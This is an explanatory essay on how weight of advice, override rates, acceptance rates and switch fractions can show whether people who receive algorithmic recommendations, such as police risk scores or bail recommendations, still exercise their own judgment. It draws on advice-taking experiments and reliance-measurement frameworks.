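# Weight of Advice and Override Rates as Evidence of Retained Human Judgment

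## What weight of advice and override rates measure

Researchers and auditors often use two numbers to judge whether people who get computed recommendations at work, such as risk scores or suggested diagnoses, still decide for themselves. Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between that estimate and the advice. Override rate is the share of a system's outputs that the responsible person rejects or changes.

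Suppose a program computes a risk score for each report of domestic violence, and a police officer must either confirm or replace it. The officer confirms 95 out of 100 scores, close to the rate auditors have reported for VioGén, the system Spanish police use for this purpose. Formally, the officer decides every case, since no score takes effect without the officer's confirmation. It is harder to tell whether the officer's own view of each case affects the outcome.

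A person retains judgment when the final decision depends on their own assessment of the case and would have differed had that assessment differed. A signed form cannot establish this, because it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. An officer who studies the file, thinks the risk is high and then sees a score of "high" shows concurrence, because the officer's own assessment supports the program's answer. Deference means adopting the system's answer without such an assessment. An officer shows deference by confirming "high" without opening the file, or by studying the file, judging the risk low and giving way anyway. A more ordinary case falls between concurrence and deference. The officer treats the score as evidence and revises an honest opinion in response. Psychologists had studied this kind of revision between people well before anyone applied their measure of it to algorithms.

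### The judge-advisor design

In the usual experiment, a participant called the judge gives a first estimate of some quantity, receives an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a final estimate. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced this arrangement in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they were responding to a gap between two bodies of research. Work on group decisions mostly studied equal partners who had to agree on a joint answer, while work on individual decisions left out other people. Neither fitted decisions that one person makes after hearing from others, as when a patient consults a doctor or a manager consults staff.

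The design gives the judge the final decision. Treffenstädt writes that people who take advice "fully remain in control" of their final judgments. This is true of their authority, and the police officer has the same authority in all 100 cases. But someone with that authority can still defer to the advice. The experiments were meant to measure how much advice influences judgments and what that influence depends on, not to distinguish authority from deference.

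People may move toward advice out of courtesy or to share responsibility, as well as because they find it informative. In an early experiment reported in *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to a low, medium or high level on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then withdrew feedback and made advice available. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help outright. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for a serious error. The courtesy motive should weaken when the advisor is an algorithm, since it has no feelings to hurt, but the wish to share responsibility could easily survive.

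Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People discounted advice relative to their own opinion. They also formed views of an advisor's reliability quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, treat the first of these studies as typical of research on advice taking. In that study, students answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the first discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. They were then shown another person's estimate for each, whether they wanted it or not, and answered again for a small bonus.

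Later work largely kept to that pattern. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, of which 81.8% included laboratory experiments and 22.4% included field data. In the typical experiment, participants decide within minutes, on the advice of an anonymous stranger, with a small payment at stake. In the typical field study, managers recall how much they sought advice, and their answers can't be compared with a weight of advice. So researchers developed the measure in conditions different from those of the officer, who has a caseload, a superior and their name on the file.

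### Calculating weight of advice

The formula compares two distances:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110. The advice was 40 above the first estimate and the person moved 10 toward it, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person kept the first estimate, 0.5 means they gave the estimate and the advice equal weight (here, settling on 120), and 1 means they adopted the advice unchanged.

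Advice can be above or below the first estimate without affecting the calculation, because the signs cancel. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) includes a sample question in which a respondent dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and an advisor proposes 1830. If the respondent then settled on 1890, the estimate would have moved 15 years out of a possible 75, a weight of 0.2. Weights can also fall below 0 or above 1. Someone who starts at 100, hears 140 and retreats to 90 has a weight of −0.25, and someone who overshoots to 150 has a weight of 1.25. Such answers are uncommon. In more than 95% of Yaniv's cases, the final estimate fell between the first estimate and the advice.

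When the advice equals the person's first estimate, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. The measure therefore excludes cases of full initial agreement, an omission that matters a good deal for the question of control.

In Yaniv's first study, 30 students gave a best estimate for each of 15 dates and a range they thought 95% likely to contain the truth. In a second round, they saw each question again with their own earlier answer and one estimate that a computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50 from other students. They never learned the correct answers. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

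At least part of the resistance to advice behind such a low figure seems to come from people's attachment to whatever they believe they said before, which is a poor substitute for assessing the case. Yaniv's explanation suggests instead that people are holding on to their own judgment. They can recall the reasons behind their own estimate but have no access to the advisor's reasons, so their own number has more support in their minds. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews the research, describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues (2018) in which the experimenters secretly swapped participants' first estimates with the advice. Participants then favored the number labeled as their own, although it was the advisor's. If access to reasons fully explained the preference, that number should have lost its advantage after the swap.

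### Override rate, acceptance rate and switch fraction

An officer who replaces five scores out of 100 has an override rate of 5%. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that the person lets stand, here 95%. Both rates count every case, including those in which the officer would have given the same score unaided. Calculating them requires only a log of the system's outputs and the final decisions, which an organization that runs such a system will often keep anyway.

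When people choose among options instead of naming a number, experimenters have long used something close to an acceptance rate. According to Treffenstädt, the usual measure is the proportion of decisions in which the judge's final answer matched the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this measure does not separate people who rely on the output from people whose own judgment agrees with it. Researchers who want to separate them have used the switch fraction. Among cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice, it is the share in which the person changed to the advice.

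Suppose the officer had recorded a score for each of the 100 reports before seeing the program's, and the two scores differed in 20 cases. The officer switched to the program's score in 15 of those and kept the original score in five, so the switch fraction is 15/20, or 0.75. Now suppose a colleague's first scores had differed from the program's in only five cases, and the colleague kept the original score in all five. The colleague's switch fraction is 0. Both officers have an override rate of 5%, and a log of outputs and final decisions would show no difference between them.

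| Measure | Calculation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | (final − first) / (advice − first) | First estimate, advice, final estimate |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the advice, divided by cases in which the first answer differed from it | First answer, advice, final answer |
| Override rate | Outputs rejected or changed, divided by all outputs | Output, final decision |
| Acceptance rate | 1 − override rate | Output, final decision |

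When there are only two options, a person whose first answer differs from the advice can either keep that answer, which gives a weight of advice of 0, or adopt the advice, which gives a weight of 1. The average weight of advice over such cases is the switch fraction. With numerical estimates, a person can also move part of the way toward the advice, which a switch fraction cannot measure.

Both measures require a first answer, meaning the decision or estimate that a person records before seeing the system's output. People seldom record one in ordinary work. If the score is already on the screen when the officer opens the file, the officer never forms a view without it, and no later analysis of the log can recover one. Løhre and Halkjelsvik analyzed an exception, a Norwegian game show in which contestants had to give a numerical estimate before they could ask relatives, celebrities or their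 home town for another. Across 147 such requests by 49 contestants, the mean weight of advice was 0.58, about twice Yaniv's figure. The comparison is loose because the contestants chose when to ask, and presumably did so when they felt unsure.

Conversational systems make the difficulty worse. A person drafting a report with a large language model repeatedly reads its replies and rephrases their questions. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the user's contribution then cannot be cleanly separated from the system's, and that the system can influence both how the user frames a problem and which answer they give. A user may also accept one claim in a reply while doubting the next, so there is no obvious unit to count when calculating a switch fraction or an override rate.

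### Control and accuracy

A person can have control over a decision, meaning that their own assessment shaped it, without the decision being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. For example, the officer might interview a woman, read the history, learn that her former partner has moved abroad and lower a score of "high" to "low". If the man returns the next week and attacks her, the officer's assessment was wrong, but it still shaped the decision, because a different reading of the file would have led to a different one. In another case, the officer might confirm "high" without opening the file, and the threat might turn out to be real. The decision would then be correct, even though the officer did nothing but confirm the score.

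Much of the research on advice is about accuracy. Yaniv paid students for estimates with lower than average error and examined whether using advice made their estimates more accurate. Researchers call a weight below 0.5 "egocentric discounting" because, when judge and advisor are equally good, an even average of the two usually beats either alone. The right weight depends on the quality of the advisor. *Context of advice* notes that a judge should give no weight to a random number generator and more than half to an advisor who is more accurate than the judge. Participants in one such experiment, by Schultze and colleagues, gave randomly generated numbers about as much weight as advice from people who weren't labeled as highly expert. These benchmarks measure the accuracy of the final estimate but not whose judgment produced it, since a judge who adopts an expert's estimate in full may have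 examined it closely or simply copied it.

Ibrahim and colleagues report a common definition of overreliance with two parts: adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. Only the second part could apply to the officer who confirmed a correct score without reading the file. A test that counts accepted wrong outputs would pass that officer, and if the program were accurate enough, it would also pass an officer who never opened any file.

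The 95 confirmations may mean that the officer judged those cases the same way as the program did, or that the officer had stopped looking at them. Each of the five overrides may be a correction based on the file, or a reflex, such as changing a score now and then to seem attentive. A person with a weight of advice of 0.25 may have examined the advice and found it weak, or may have moved a token distance toward it without examining it.

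## Why agreement does not show who decided

An acceptance rate includes both the answers an officer would have given anyway and the answers the officer took from the program. Two officers who treat disagreements very differently can therefore both confirm 95 scores out of 100.

### The acceptance formula

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as "high" or "low" risk. Let q be the chance that the officer, working without the program, would give the same answer as the program. The other cases, a share of 1 − q, are would-be disagreements. Let d be the share of would-be disagreements in which the officer goes along with the program. If the officer never abandons an answer that the program shares, the acceptance rate A is

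A = q + (1 − q)d

and solving for d gives

d = (A − q) / (1 − q)

An acceptance rate of 0.95 is consistent with very different values of d:

| q | Would-be disagreements per 100 reports | Number in which the officer goes along | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 18 | 13 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

When q is 0.95, the officer would have made the same 100 decisions without the program, but when q is 0.50, the program changed 45 of them.

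An auditor can calculate A from a log of outputs and final decisions, but not q, because q concerns what the officer would have decided in a situation that did not occur. Even with a million reports, the auditor could calculate A to several decimal places and still know only that d lies between 0 and 0.95.

The accuracy of the officer and the program doesn't determine q either. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), so q is 0.82. If they never err on the same report, q is 0.80, and if they always err on the same reports, q is 1. Some overlap seems likely when both work from the same file, but the accuracy figures don't show how much.

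High acceptance rates also make d very sensitive to small errors in q. At an acceptance rate of 0.95, lowering q from 0.95 to 0.90 raises d from 0 to 0.50, so an audit would need a precise estimate of q. Trends are equally hard to interpret. A rise in acceptance from 0.91 to 0.95 could mean that the officer became more compliant, with d rising from 0.50 to 0.72 while q stayed at 0.82. It could also occur with no change in the officer's behavior, if an improved program raised q from 0.82 to 0.90 while d stayed at 0.50.

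Researchers who define reliance formally exclude cases where the person and the AI already agree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. This is d, which is undefined when the two recommendations match. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI's help, and also excluded cases in which the first answer matched the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on appropriate reliance. The reviewers selected 22 papers and rejected several others that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

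Although d describes only disagreements, it also bears on agreements, because retained judgment depends on what would have happened if the officer had assessed the case differently. If an officer with a d of 0.90 reads a file as "high" and confirms a score of "high", the score would probably have stood even if the officer had read the file as "low". This assumes the officer would treat that file like the ones on which disagreements actually arise, which may be closer calls where giving way is easier to justify. According to research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people can also scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

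The formula also fails when an officer overrides scores they agree with. An officer who agrees with all 100 scores but changes five to seem attentive has an acceptance rate of 0.95 and a q of 1. Because the officer never disagrees with a score, d is undefined. An auditor who applied the formula with a q of, say, 0.82 would conclude that this officer had given way in 72% of disagreements.

### Which disagreements the person gives up

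Even a correct value of d would not show why people go along with a program. They may be giving in to it, or they may have looked again and found that it was right. How often they go along doesn't distinguish these, though the cases in which they do so can provide some evidence.

Suppose two officers handle the same 1,000 reports. Each officer is right 90% of the time when working alone, the program is also right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each officer would therefore agree with the program on 820 reports, of which both get 810 right and 10 wrong. Of the 180 would-be disagreements, the program is right in 90 and the officer in the other 90. A selective officer always goes along when the program is right and in 44% of cases when it is wrong. An indiscriminate officer goes along in 72% of disagreements regardless. Rounded to the nearest five, their results are:

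| | Selective officer | Indiscriminate officer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared answers confirmed | 820 | 820 |
| Goes along when the program is right (90 reports) | 90 | 65 |
| Goes along when the program is wrong (90 reports) | 40 | 65 |
| Outputs accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Correct final decisions | 950 | 900 |

Both officers have an acceptance rate of 95% and a d of 0.72, but final accuracy is about 95% for the selective officer and 90% for the indiscriminate one. The indiscriminate officer would have been just as accurate ignoring the program.

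Guo and colleagues' framework distinguishes the two officers by comparing each one's score with what a rational decision-maker could achieve. The rational baseline is the best score possible when always following the same source, either the AI or the person's own answer, and here it is 90%. The rational benchmark is the best score possible when choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available information. If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 99%, because both answers are wrong on only 10 reports.

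The framework then calculates how well someone could do by going along as often as these officers, in 72% of disagreements, but in the best-chosen cases. The result is 95%. The four points between 99% and 95% are reliance loss, which comes from going along too often and is the same for both officers. Any further shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from going along in the wrong cases. It is zero for the selective officer and five points for the indiscriminate one. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark. That gap is nine points here, so the four-point reliance loss is about 0.44 and the five-point discrimination loss is about 0.56.

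Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment on law school admission questions in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. A reanalysis showed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions, was far larger. A campaign to make participants override the AI more often would have addressed the smaller loss.

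The framework measures payoffs, so it provides only indirect evidence about control. Low discrimination loss suggests that something about each case affected whether the person deferred to the program, but it need not have been the person's own assessment. If the program displays a confidence level and the officer defers whenever it is high, the officer may distinguish good outputs from bad ones quite well without opening a file. High discrimination loss doesn't show that the person exercised no judgment, since a poor assessment can still determine the outcome.

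More direct evidence comes from asking people how sure they are before they see the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the first answer differed from the AI's. When participants were more confident in their first answer, they were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, where 1 would mean no association). The analysis controlled for whether the participant and the AI were right, so the pattern is not simply due to correct answers being easier to defend. These participants seem to have weighed their own view against the advice. The sample is small, though, and the researchers chose the analysis after the fact.

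### The ideal override rate

The acceptance rate can't show who decided, and setting a fixed minimum for overrides, such as 5%, doesn't solve the problem, because the right number of overrides depends on how often the system is wrong.

A perfect discriminator always recognizes which answer is right when their own differs from the system's, so they override only when the system is wrong and they are right. If their own answer is right with probability p, the system's is right with probability s, and the two err independently, the ideal override rate is p(1 − s). For a person who is right 90% of the time, that is 9% of the outputs of a 90% accurate system and 0.9% of the outputs of a 99% accurate one. A less accurate person should override less, so someone who is right 60% of the time would ideally override 6% of the 90% accurate system's outputs. If the person shares all of the system's errors,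 the ideal rate is zero.

A 5% override target means 50 overrides in 1,000 reports. With the 90% accurate program, a perfect discriminator would make 90 overrides, so an officer who stopped at 50 would leave 40 correctable errors uncorrected. With the 99% accurate program, only 10 outputs are wrong, so an officer who made 50 overrides would replace at least 40 correct scores with incorrect ones.

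Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out general limits on overrides for decisions with two options. A person who overrides a system at more than twice its error rate will be less accurate than the system alone, because harmful overrides will outnumber helpful ones. The limit is 20% for a 90% accurate system and 2% for a 99% accurate one. Meeting the 5% target with the 99% accurate system would therefore guarantee a worse result than never overriding it.

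Accepting a system's outputs at the right rate doesn't guarantee a good result either. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of 10 decisions in which a system gets seven right and a person accepts seven of its outputs. If the person overrides the three errors, all 10 final decisions are correct. If the person overrides three correct outputs instead, only four final decisions are correct.

The same difficulty affects definitions of excessive reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that a person accepts too much:

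- The acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy.
- The person accepts incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones.
- The person accepts incorrect suggestions that they would have got right alone more often than correct suggestions that they would have got wrong alone.

Comparing acceptance with accuracy flags both the selective and the indiscriminate officer, since each accepts 95% of a 90% accurate program's outputs. Comparing incorrect with correct suggestions flags neither, because even the indiscriminate officer accepts about 97% of correct scores and 75% of wrong ones. The last test comes closest to separating them. The selective officer goes along with 44% of the wrong scores and all of the right ones, while the indiscriminate officer goes along with 72% of each and so falls exactly on the boundary. This test requires a first answer and a known correct answer for every case,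 as do the two measures von Felten and colleagues used, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

When a system is very accurate, the override rate also differs little between careful and careless officers. With a 99% accurate program, an officer who examines every file and makes no avoidable mistake will override nine scores in 1,000, while one who never opens a file will override none. If an organization required more overrides, the careless officer could comply at once by changing scores at random, but the careful one could comply only by making worse decisions. Because a high rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organizations combine correction rates with qualitative case reviews.

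### Blame, effort and institutional pressure

People may go along with the system because they have changed their minds or because they failed to think. They also go along while still believing the system is wrong, because overriding it would have drawbacks for them.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this loss. A decision-maker receives a recommendation, then chooses between a safe and a risky action. Any mistake brings a loss, and a mistake that went against the recommendation brings an extra personal loss. A recommendation can therefore affect a decision both by providing information about the case and by changing what the decision-maker stands to lose.

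In the officer's case, the safe action is to confirm a score of "high" and the risky action is to lower it. Suppose that unnecessary protection counts as a loss of 1 and a failure to protect as a loss of 4. An officer who minimizes expected loss will lower the score if the chance of another attack is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the officer also faces an inquiry or a damaged career, counted as a further loss of 5, if they lower a "high" score and an attack follows. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. An officer who has read the file, taken the score into account and put the chance at 15% would have lowered the score on the merits but now confirms it, deferring to the score despite having paid attention to the case.

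McLaughlin and Spiess prove that adherence never falls, and generally rises, as the penalty grows. With a large enough penalty, people depart from the recommendation only when they are sure. So if an auditor finds that an officer made only a few overrides and that nearly all were correct, the officer may have excellent judgment, or may have suppressed every risky override. In the model, adhering to avoid the penalty also means that decisions stop reflecting what people know and the algorithm often does not, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. In some settings, this loss is large enough that giving no recommendation would be better.

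The pressure to follow a recommendation can depend on what it recommends. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail may face an outcry if the defendant commits a crime. A judge who jails a defendant against a recommendation to release will rarely be proved wrong, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if free. McLaughlin and Spiess give similar examples for doctors, who have more to fear from a missed diagnosis than from an unnecessary test. An overall override rate would not show this difference, since a judge could overrule lenient recommendations freely and harsh ones almost never.

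An organization can produce this behavior without checking on or threatening anyone. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same pattern from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, if people treat the recommended action as their reference point. An officer who weighs such losses twice as heavily as gains would act as though the penalty for wrongly lowering a score were 4, which would put the threshold at 1/9, or about 11%.

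Albright's work on bail decisions in Kentucky suggests that liability matters in practice. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, judges there already had algorithmic predictions when the state introduced explicit recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation, which gives them a reason to agree with it.

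Effort can have the same effect as blame. In an extension of their model, McLaughlin and Spiess attach a fixed cost to every departure from a recommendation, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. An override form that takes half an hour would be such a cost. If filling in the form counts as 0.5 on the scale above, the officer's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, the same shift that the penalty of 5 produced. The officer's decisions alone would not show whether effort or blame caused the shift. If the fixed cost exceeds 1, the officer will confirm a "high" score even when certain that the woman is in no danger. The penalty for mistakes could not produce that result, since an officer who is certain of being right expects no penalty.

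Most workplaces require a reason for overriding a recommendation but not for confirming it, so disagreeing takes longer whether or not anyone is later blamed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring a documented reason for agreement as well. It also warns against measuring staff by throughput, because overrides can then hurt their careers. An officer whose superior counts completed files has a reason to confirm a doubtful score even if no one would criticize an override. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, attributes ceremonial sign-off to overloaded reviewers and to output fluent enough to discourage questions. It adds that oversight depends on whether an institution is willing to accept the downsides of an override.

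These explanations call for different remedies. Better training will not help an officer who already knows that the score is wrong, and protection from blame will not help one who has no time to read the file. An acceptance rate of 95% is compatible with any mixture of these explanations.

### Deference as a considered policy

Suppose an officer compares the program's record over several years with their own, finds that the program is right more often, and decides to confirm every score from then on. The officer's override rate is then zero and d is 1. But the officer chose this practice after weighing evidence, and might reasonably object to being told they had surrendered their judgment.

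The objection has merit because a person can control two things, the case and the policy. They control the case if their assessment of it affects the decision, and they control the policy if their assessment of the system affects whether and when they follow it. The officer who confirms every score because the system has a good record has given up control over the case but still controls the policy.

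The case for regarding this as a full exercise of judgment is strongest when people cannot tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a person is equally likely to override correct and incorrect outputs, their expected accuracy rises steadily with the share they accept and never exceeds the system's own. With a 70% accurate system, such a person is right 58% of the time if they accept 70% of its outputs, and 70% of the time if they accept them all. Someone who understood this about themselves would choose to stop overriding, and it would be odd to call that choice a failure to think. Guo and colleagues' rational baseline likewise describes someone who compares two sources and then commits to the better one.

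There is evidence that people would often do better by always following the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, participants would have scored higher in every condition by always following the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants' own answers. A judge or participant who insisted on deciding each case would have kept control but made more errors, and in court other people bear the consequences of those errors.

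The argument against a policy of acceptance is that once the officer has decided to confirm every score, nothing in a file can change the outcome. That includes facts the program never received, such as the woman's former partner having moved abroad or returned last week. The program's good record shows that it is usually right, but not whether it is right about her. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) identifies a similar gap in research on decision support, which mostly explains how people come to trust a system and seldom how to judge whether to rely on a specific recommendation.

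The policy may also leave the officer without the kind of knowledge that justified it. The officer adopted it after comparing the program's decisions with their own, but once they stop assessing cases, they have nothing new to compare. If the program gets worse, the officer will learn of it only from outcomes, which may arrive late or not at all. If the police assign an officer to each report so that somebody will consider it, a general decision to rely on the program does not serve that purpose, even if it is sensible.

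A defender of considered deference can partly answer this by adding exceptions to the policy. The officer might confirm every score unless the file contains an event too recent to be in the program's data, and might assess a sample of reports without the program to check that it still performs well. These changes improve the policy, but they do so by giving the officer back some control over the case. The officer has to open each file to look for recent events, and finding one can change the decision.

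An officer who confirms every score out of considered deference therefore retains judgment over the policy of deferring but not over the individual case, however good the reasons for deferring. Whether control over the policy is enough depends on why a human is making the decision. It may be enough if the only aim is to minimize errors, but it is not enough if the person being assessed has been promised individual consideration.

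It also matters who adopted the policy. If a police chief orders officers to confirm all scores, the chief controls the policy, and the officers control neither the policy nor the cases. If an officer adopts it privately while signing a form certifying that they reviewed each report, the officer has control that nobody granted and that others cannot examine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for meaningful control that help separate these situations. Tracking requires the system's behavior to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires the behavior to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An open and well-informed policy of acceptance could meet the tracing condition through the chief, and the tracking condition if the chief would suspend the program when its errors increased. However, it would then be tracking reasons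 about the program, not about the woman in the file.

An officer who decides to confirm every score after studying the program's record produces the same override log as one who confirms every score out of boredom. Evidence that the officer decided deliberately has to come from elsewhere, such as a comparison of error rates made before the officer began confirming every score, or a record that the officer stopped doing so when the program got worse.

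## How far people move toward algorithmic advice in experiments

Unlike override logs, experiments on advice record participants' first estimates before they see the advice, so researchers can calculate how much of each estimate survives. If someone gives advice a weight of 0.3, their first estimate has a weight of 0.7, so starting 10 units higher would have raised their final estimate by 7 units. At a weight of 1, a different first estimate would not have changed the final one. Average weights in this research mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.6, which suggests that people in experiments usually retain a good deal of judgment. This inference assumes that a different first estimate would not have changed the advice or its weight, and that the first estimate was an assessment of the case rather than a guess.

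### Discounting of human advice

Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed the early experiments in 2006 and, as Løhre and Halkjelsvik report, found average weights of 0.2 to 0.3. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. None of the other characteristics they tested was an independent predictor of the overall weight, and age, gender and culture had no effect.

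Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and seldom adopted the advice outright. But in some studies, they rejected the advice more often than they compromised.

Researchers have proposed many explanations for why people discount advice so heavily, and according to *Context of advice*, none has held up fully. Confidence clearly plays a part, since people guessing someone's weight from a photograph relied more on advice when the photograph was blurry. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to people's confidence in their first estimate combined with low trust in the advice. But Soll and Mannes found that people discounted advice more than their own ratings of the advisor's ability would justify.

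Anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already considered, doesn't explain discounting either, because people still favor the estimate labeled as their own after researchers swap the labels. A lack of skill at combining estimates doesn't explain it, since people combine them accurately when none is their own. *Context of advice* suggests that discounting may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where advisors can have their own interests, give a question less thought or be unclear.

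If confidence lowers the weight of advice, a low weight doesn't necessarily show careful assessment. *Context of advice* reviews experiments in which people took less advice when they were angry or after researchers made them feel powerful, and more when they were anxious. These feelings changed the weight although the question stayed the same. In another experiment, people gave advice more weight after thinking of reasons it might be right, and less after thinking of reasons it might be wrong. Here the weight depended on what people thought about the advice, but the average weight alone would not distinguish this from the effect of a mood.

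### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people treat advice differently when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one of its six main experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was within a pound of the truth. Some read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and the rest read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were accurate because the algorithm just averaged the estimates.

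Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.30 when it was labelled as human and 0.45 when it was labelled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive, funny and enjoyable one person would find another. The table shows the mean weight of advice in each comparison.

| Task | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label |
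|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, advice from a group or an algorithm | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, advice from one person or an algorithm | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Visual estimate, with details of how each source produced its advice | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

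In the first four comparisons, the advice was identical under both labels, so the label alone caused the difference. The label contained no information about the man in the photograph. If participants' first guess had been 10 pounds higher, their final guess would have been about 7 pounds higher under the human label and 5.5 pounds higher under the algorithm label. The algorithm label therefore reduced the weight participants gave their own guess, but that weight was still more than half.

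People may also have reasonably assumed that an algorithm would calculate more carefully than a person. In the experiment with 671 participants, they had a good reason to prefer the algorithm, because its advice used estimates from 314 people, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They fell short by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm. They trusted the algorithm more than the person, but still held on to their own guesses when adopting the algorithm's advice unchanged would have been sensible.

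### Choosing between oneself and an algorithm

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment than when it was another person's. The researchers told 403 participants that they would estimate how a U.S. state ranked in airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any data about the state, participants chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves.

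Logg and colleagues concluded that some earlier evidence of distrust in algorithms may reflect people's high opinion of themselves. The 66% decided, before making their own estimates, that those estimates would not affect their bonuses. Unlike in an ordinary advice experiment, nothing they later noticed in the data could change what they earned. They had a reason for this choice, since participants generally expected the algorithm to be more accurate. Their choice resembles the officer's considered policy of confirming every score. Weight of advice cannot measure such a choice, because people make it before they have a first estimate to revise.

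The airline task came from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), the best-known evidence for algorithm aversion. According to Logg and colleagues, participants in those experiments chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average, and were more forgiving of human mistakes. Those who had not seen any results either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. Other researchers have still cited the work as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

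A person who rejects an algorithm after seeing it fail is using evidence about the algorithm, but not necessarily about the current case. A police officer who loses faith in a risk program after one bad miss may override it more often without reading any file more carefully. The officer's own assessments would then have more influence, but they might be no better informed.

Even aversion after visible mistakes has proved hard to reproduce. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies in which participants received feedback showing that an algorithm was good but not perfect. Participants then saw identical advice under different labels, and discounted it less when they believed an algorithm had produced at least part of it. The conference abstract gives no weights, so the size of the effect is unclear.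 The results may differ from those of Dietvorst and colleagues partly because participants in a judge-advisor experiment can move partway toward the advice, whereas participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had to choose one source.

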